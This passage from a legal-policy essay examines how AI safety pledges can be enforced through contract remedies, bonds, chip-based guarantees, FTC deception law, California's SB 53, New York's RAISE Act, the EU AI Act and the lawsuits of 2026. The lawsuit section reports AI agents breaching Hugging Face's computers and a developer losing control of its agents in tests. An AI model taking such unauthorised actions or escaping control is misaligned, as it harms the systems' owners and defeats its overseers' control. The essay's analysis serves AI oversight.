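Proving a loss is much harder for a non-profit than it was for Microsoft, which had the bills for moving a distribution centre. On the day of a release, the non-profit has probably lost nothing but staff time. It also could not recover its legal fees as Microsoft did, because Microsoft's award covered separate lawsuits that Motorola had brought in breach of its promise. In the United States, each side in a contract lawsuit normally pays its own legal fees. If a clause awarded fees to successful enforcers, a non-profit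 that lost might have to pay Marlow millions, because California law generally gives the other side the same right to fees if it wins.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose Marlow would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model five weeks before its safeguards pass. It sees a 40% chance that someone will detect the breach and successfully enforce the pledge. Assume that Marlow keeps the $500 million either way, pays any penalty at once, and cares only about the average outcome. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if:

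0.4 × penalty > $500 million

The penalty must therefore exceed $1.25 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.4). An award the size of Microsoft's would have an expected cost of less than $6 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the penalty can be smaller if a court makes Marlow give up the whole gain whenever enforcement succeeds.

| Chance of detection and enforcement | Penalty needed if Marlow keeps the gain | Penalty needed if Marlow loses the gain when caught |
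|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 40% | $1.25 billion | $750 million |
| 80% | $625 million | $125 million |
| 95% | $526 million | $26 million |

Delay also raises the required amount. If Marlow can earn 10% a year on its money and pays five years later without interest, the $1.25 billion has to rise to about $2 billion.

The 40% figure is probably too low for an open breach, because the enforcers would notice a public launch without a Confirmation within hours. It is more realistic for a company that obtained its Confirmation by hiding a bad test result. Damage to Marlow's reputation would reduce the penalty needed, but a company close to bankruptcy may ignore even a huge penalty because it could not pay it.

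### The rule against penalties

Even if Marlow agreed to pay $1.25 billion for a breach, a court would probably refuse to enforce that payment term. American law lets the parties to a contract fix damages in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. If the sum is mainly a threat to make someone perform, it is an unenforceable penalty, and the claimant has to prove its actual loss.

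Under section 1671 of California's Civil Code, such a clause in a business contract is valid unless the party resisting it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. But in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's Supreme Court required a reasonable relationship between the sum and the harm the parties could have anticipated. The $1.25 billion is based on Marlow's profit and its chance of escaping, neither of which measures anyone else's loss.

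English law has been more flexible since *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015). A driver who overstayed in a free car park had to pay £85, although he had caused the operator no loss. The UK Supreme Court held that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and that the charge was not out of all proportion to it. A safety body could defend a large sum on similar grounds. This is an advantage of English law, but it may not justify the time a California judge would need to apply that law in an emergency.

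There are two better ways to justify a substantial payment in California. The pledge can include an estimate of what the Body would spend after a forbidden release on testing the model, watching for misuse and warning people at risk. It can also cite the sales that rival signatories would lose. Those losses might justify a larger sum, but making a company pay its competitors for releasing a product early would invite an antitrust lawsuit.

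The other way is to ask the court to take away Marlow's profit. American courts occasionally do this when someone deliberately breaks a contract and ordinary damages are inadequate. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to hand over part of its gain from using more river water than an agreement between the states allowed. It is uncertain whether a California court would do the same for an AI pledge.

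### Comparing the remedies

An injunction against release makes Marlow keep its promise not to act. *Specific performance* is an order that Marlow do something it promised, such as giving the panel its test records. A *forfeitable bond* is money that Marlow puts at risk in advance. The simplest form is a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the Body when the Body presents a specified document. The bank does not examine the dispute, so Marlow has to pay before it can contest the claim.

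| Remedy | How well it deters | How quickly it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Very well if it comes before the release, because the company loses the gain | A day or two for a temporary order | Cannot recover copied weights |
| Specific performance | Moderately, since the company only has to do what it promised | Usually months, unless a judge makes a temporary order | Judges dislike supervising complicated work |
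| Agreed damages | Only as well as the penalty rule allows | Months or years if the company refuses to pay | The company can challenge the sum before paying |
| Forfeitable bond | Better than agreed damages of the same size, because payment is more certain | Days after a finding of breach | The company can still sue to get the money back |
| Loss of membership benefits | Poorly for a large company, unless buyers insist on membership | Days after a decision | The company may not need the benefits |

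The drafter should combine the injunction with a bond and the loss of benefits. The injunction is the main remedy before a release. If the enforcers are too late to prevent the release, the company still stands to lose the bond and the benefits.

> 10. (a) The Company agrees that money cannot make up for a Release that breaches this Pledge. A court may forbid the Release, order the Company to end all access to the model, and order it to do anything else this Pledge requires. The Company gives up any right to security from a claimant who seeks such an order.
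>
> (b) While any part of this Pledge applies, the Company will maintain a letter of credit for $100 million in favour of the Body.
>
> (c) If the Technical Panel finds that the Company Released a Covered Model without a valid Confirmation, the Body may draw the full amount at once. It may spend the money only on testing that model, preventing its misuse and warning people at risk. It will return any unspent money after two years.
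>
> (d) After such a finding, the Company loses access to the Shared Tests and its place on the Body's list of signatories until it has ended the breach or, if that is impossible, done all it reasonably can to limit the harm. The Body will give written reasons, and the Company may appeal to the independent directors.
>
> (e) The Body will pay the reasonable legal costs of an organisation in the Schedule if an independent lawyer considers its claim well founded.

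Clause 7(b) should also let the panel decide the question in paragraph (c), and clause 5 should let the named organisations enforce clause 10.

Returning the unspent money makes it harder for Marlow to argue that the payment is a penalty. It also weakens the deterrent, because Marlow may get most of the money back. Even if Marlow lost the full $100 million and its $500 million gain every time enforcement succeeded, the chance of success would have to exceed about 83% to make the breach unprofitable. Drafters can do more to raise that chance, through early notice and protection for employees who report breaches, than to increase the payment, which a court may strike down.

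### Chips that would enforce a promise

A technical mechanism could in principle block a release without a court. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. This processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved chips could run the model, with its safeguards in place. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

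For the sample pledge, Marlow's chips could block the release of usable weights until they received the evaluator's digital signature. This would help most against publication of the weights, because a court order would probably come too late to prevent it. It would help less if Marlow obtained the Confirmation by deceiving the evaluator, because the signature would be genuine.

In April 2025 this was still a design proposal. Some AI chips could already encrypt data while processing it, but Nvidia's version did not yet work across several chips, which training a frontier model requires. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The enclosures would need to resist attacks by governments, and every party would need to trust the factories that made them.

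Someone would also have to control the rules on the chips, and the proposal allows for anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. If Marlow could change the rules alone, it could remove the restriction when it wanted to release the model, so the Body or the evaluator would have to hold one of the keys.

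## Enforcement by public authorities and public-interest suits

The sample pledge works because the company signs it. Most existing AI pledges are only statements on a website, but a public authority can sometimes act on those too, because misleading the public can be illegal even without a contract.

### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC has to show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on the statement. It also presumes that express claims are material. This makes deception easier to prove than promissory estoppel, where the claimant has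 to show reliance.

Soon after the White House announced AI companies' pledges in 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC also judges a statement by the "net impression" it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording does not always protect a company. The firm conceded that many of the pledges were vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested the theory.

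The FTC can most easily use a statement about an existing fact, such as "outside experts tested this model". "We care deeply about safety" is too general to be false, and "We intend to test every model" is true if the company intended it when it said so. A promise not to release a model until its safety is confirmed is more useful than either, but the company can answer that it meant the promise and later changed its mind. If it revised the promise on its website before the release, the FTC may struggle to find a misleading statement.

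The FTC has sometimes acted against such changes. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to details customers had provided under the old promise. An AI company's customers have usually given up nothing comparable by the time it weakens a safety framework.

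Materiality could also be a problem. A hospital may choose a model because of its safeguards, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether an evaluator has checked its answers about viruses, and the people most at risk may not be customers.

Even a successful case may come too late. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main means of recovering consumers' money in court. The FTC can still obtain an order governing future conduct and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Marlow, the company in the earlier examples, might come under an order after its first forbidden release and face a large penalty only after a second.

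The FTC's current policy leaves some room for such a case. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" of easing burdens on AI companies while still pursuing false claims about AI products. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review cases and orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In response, the FTC cancelled an order in December 2025 against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. In its false-claims cases, one company had to stop exaggerating the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text, and a media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations but actually resold email lists.

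In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI systems that secretly put other aims ahead of accuracy. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing those aims, but not in fine print. The same principle would make it harder for an AI company to rely on a standard disclaimer the way Moderna did in England. The agency still pursues cases like a false claim that an evaluator had confirmed a model's safeguards, but it probably wouldn't pursue a dangerous release that involved no false statement.

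### What the FTC achieved with patent promises

The FTC obtained several settlements over FRAND commitments, starting with N-Data in 2008. In 2012 Bosch agreed to stop seeking injunctions over certain patents for car repair equipment, as a condition of buying the business that owned them. In 2013 Google, which had bought Motorola's phone business, agreed not to seek injunctions over essential patents until it had offered the other side a licence and binding arbitration. Because these cases settled, no court decided whether breaking a FRAND commitment was an unfair practice.

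The FTC did go to trial against Qualcomm, which sells phone chips and owns patents essential to mobile standards. Qualcomm refused to license those patents to rival chip makers. In 2019 a federal judge in California ruled that this and other practices broke antitrust law. The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), holding that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals. The court did not decide whether Qualcomm had broken a FRAND commitment, but it held that the remedy for any such breach was in contract and patent law.

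The court distinguished an earlier case in which a patent holder had allegedly tried to get a standards body to choose its technology by making a FRAND promise it never meant to keep. Such deception might violate antitrust law, but breaking an honest promise later does not do so by itself. Antitrust law is even less likely to apply to a broken safety pledge, because a company that releases a dangerous model early may be increasing competition.

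The Qualcomm case also shows how much public enforcement depends on who is in office. The FTC filed it three days before President Trump's first inauguration, over the dissent of a commissioner who soon became acting chairman. The Justice Department later supported Qualcomm in court against the FTC.

### California's SB 53

A legislature can avoid the uncertainties of deception law by requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does this for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

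The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators. The law itself sets no threshold and does not require the company to promise that an evaluator will approve anything. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

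False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, are illegal if they are material, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill.

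Other claimants may be able to sue indirectly under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over "unlawful" business practices. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court let customers use that law to sue over breaches of a banking statute that did not itself give them a right to sue. SB 53 reserves its penalty for the Attorney General but preserves other legal remedies, so a non-profit could ask for an injunction against a company that ignores its own framework. The company would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state, and the question appears to be unsettled.

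The law could also change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

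### Weakening the framework first

Suppose Marlow's published framework contains the sample pledge, but Marlow has signed no contract. It has a finished model but no Confirmation. What SB 53 allows depends on the order in which Marlow acts.

- *Marlow releases the model on Monday and rewrites the framework on Tuesday.* It has failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier example, Marlow stood to gain $500 million from the release.
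- *Marlow publishes a weaker framework on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday.* It has complied with the framework then in force. It must publish a justification for the change, but the law sets no standard for one, so "our competitors are ahead" may do. There is no waiting period, and nobody else has to agree.
- *Marlow changes the framework privately on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later.* The law allows 30 days to publish a material change, and it defines a framework as "documented" protocols, not published ones. Marlow could argue that the private version already applied. The Attorney General could answer that the company must comply with the document it publishes. That is the better reading, since otherwise the public could never tell which promises were in force.

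Even in the last case, Marlow must publish a report by the time it releases the model, summarising the steps it took to fulfil its framework. It would have to disclose the change in that report or risk making a misleading statement. SB 53 therefore makes it risky for Marlow to lie about the change but does little to prevent the change itself, so the drafter needs clause 9 of the sample pledge.

### New York and the European Union

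New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which is similar to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

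New York's power to write rules under the Act could matter more than the penalties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services holds this power. If it extends far enough, the office could require more detail from a company that publishes a thin framework.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code that year, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

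Under the Code, a signatory adopts a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk meets them. It must send each update to its framework, with an explanation, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company can still weaken its framework, but the weaker version has to satisfy the Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
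|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's Attorney General and the new state office |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Duties since August 2025, with powers to fine due from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |

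For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, which is large enough to deter Marlow in the earlier calculation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If a company under investigation offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. This is the most direct way in any of these laws to turn a voluntary safety promise into a legal duty, but the Commission can use it only after finding a serious risk.

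### OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California

OpenAI has already made some safety promises to public authorities as part of a bargain over its corporate structure. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan in court. They agreed not to after OpenAI made commitments to them, which Delaware recorded in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

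On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still require safeguards, including by halting a release. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes.

These undertakings have much of what made Motorola's letters to the standards bodies enforceable. OpenAI gave them in writing to identifiable authorities and got its reorganisation in return. But the committee that can halt a release is part of OpenAI, and the undertakings set no capability threshold. If the committee approves a dangerous model in good faith, OpenAI has probably complied. Members of the public would also have trouble enforcing a promise made to a state official, for the same reasons the residents lost in *Martinez v. Socoma*.

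### The lawsuits of 2026

Several public authorities and non-profits sued AI companies in 2026. The table describes their allegations. By early December, the press had reported no decision on the merits in any of these cases.

| Claimant and defendant | Filed | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI | June | Deceptive practices and public nuisance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI | 29 September | Violation of California's computer crime law |
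| Eight states v. OpenAI, in separate suits | 14 October | Mainly deceptive claims about safety, and misuse of children's data |
| Four non-profits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | 12 November | Unfair competition through dangerous AI development |
| California v. OpenAI | 16 November | Public nuisance and unfair competition |

The eight states' suits come closest to enforcing a safety pledge. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of what they call a façade of safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and it disbanded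 the team responsible the following year.

It would have been hard to sue on that promise as a contract, because OpenAI made it in a blog post and received nothing specific in return. In a deception case, the states can use it as one piece of evidence that OpenAI gave the public a false overall impression. They still have to prove that the impression was false and mattered to consumers. Most of the harms they describe, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, have little to do with the broken pledge, although Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

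In its own suit over the Hugging Face hack, California alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to contain them and misled the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state wants an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of OpenAI's gains. OpenAI does not dispute that the hack happened, but says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer faces.

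The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI over the same hack. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly entering Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing its agents to do so, and asks the court to stop the agents from hacking again. The suit doesn't rely on a pledge or a claim of deception. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a California law in force since January prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The non-profit may still have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because OpenAI learned of the hack only afterwards.

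The four non-profits seek the broadest remedy. They are asking a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so the non-profits argue that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. But a judge may well think that halting the whole industry is a question for the legislature.

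### Public and private enforcers

Unlike a non-profit, an attorney general does not need to show that the state lost anything, and in California can obtain an injunction without first guaranteeing to cover the defendant's losses. An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, but this power has limits. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and, according to Stanciuc, complained that it mostly received public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

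State lawsuits can also involve enough money to matter to a very large company. The eight states suing OpenAI are using an approach that won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The main weakness of public enforcement is that officials choose whether to act. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, while California's is a Democrat. It is reassuring that officials from both parties are suing OpenAI, but most of the October claims concern harm to children and other users, which voters readily understand. A missing evaluation may attract less interest if nobody has been hurt. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, Nolan called the case a potential first test of the law, but the group could not make the Attorney General bring it. An official may also hesitate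 to sue a major local employer, or sue an unpopular company and ignore a similar breach by another.

Elections affect private enforcers less than public authorities, and a narrow contract lets private enforcers act before anyone is harmed. However, they may lack money or have their own motives, as OpenAI alleged about Musk. A drafter should therefore want both kinds of enforcer, so that a breach can still reach a court if either the state or the non-profits decide not to sue.

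### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

Companies that can be sued over their promises have an obvious reason to make fewer. IEEE's critics said that its precise patent policy had this effect, and Anthropic's thin SB 53 document suggests that AI companies may react similarly. Companies might also say less about danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by the four non-profits, relies heavily on executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". A cautious lawyer would now advise executives to keep such estimates private.

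How much this matters depends on how many promises disappear and how much better companies keep the rest. As an invented example, suppose ten companies would publish the sample pledge if nobody could enforce it, and four would keep it. If the pledge were enforceable and signatories kept it 90% of the time, five signatures would be enough to improve on those four, because 5 × 0.9 is 4.5. The companies most likely to refuse are probably those that expected to break the pledge, so losing their signatures does less harm than it seems. Customers and legislators also learn something from a refusal that an empty promise would hide.

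The objection is stronger against laws that punish honest mistakes or candour. Three measures would reduce the problem. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company whose risk estimate turns out wrong. A legal minimum, as in Europe, prevents a company from avoiding all duties by promising nothing. A company can also keep its broader plans out of the contract. A claimant could still cite those plans in a deception case, so the company should label them accurately.

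### Connecting the pledge to public enforcement

The sample pledge can use SB 53 to give the state a role, while preventing the company from weakening its framework first:

> 11. (a) The Company will include clause 3 in every safety framework that it publishes under any law, and will keep it there while any part of this Pledge applies.
>
> (b) When the Company sends the Body a Confirmation or notice of a breach under clause 6, it will send the California Attorney General a copy.
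>
> (c) The Company will not punish, sue or silence anyone who in good faith reports a possible breach of this Pledge to the Body, an organisation in the Schedule or a public authority.
>
> (d) Nothing in this Pledge, including the limits in clause 5, restricts a public authority.

Under paragraph (a), a company covered by SB 53 that released a model without a Confirmation would break both its contract and the statute. If it first deleted clause 3 from its framework, it would avoid the statutory penalty but not the contract claim. This contract duty differs from the copied duties in *Astra* because SB 53 does not itself require anyone to wait for a Confirmation.

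Paragraph (c) fills a gap in SB 53. The law's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to certain colleagues, the Attorney General or a federal authority. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. It would not have covered the employee who warned a non-profit about Marlow's planned upload, because non-profits are not among the permitted recipients. Clause 5 should let the named organisations enforce clause 11, and let anyone who suffers retaliation enforce paragraph (c), so that an employee who has lost a job does not have to wait for someone else to sue.
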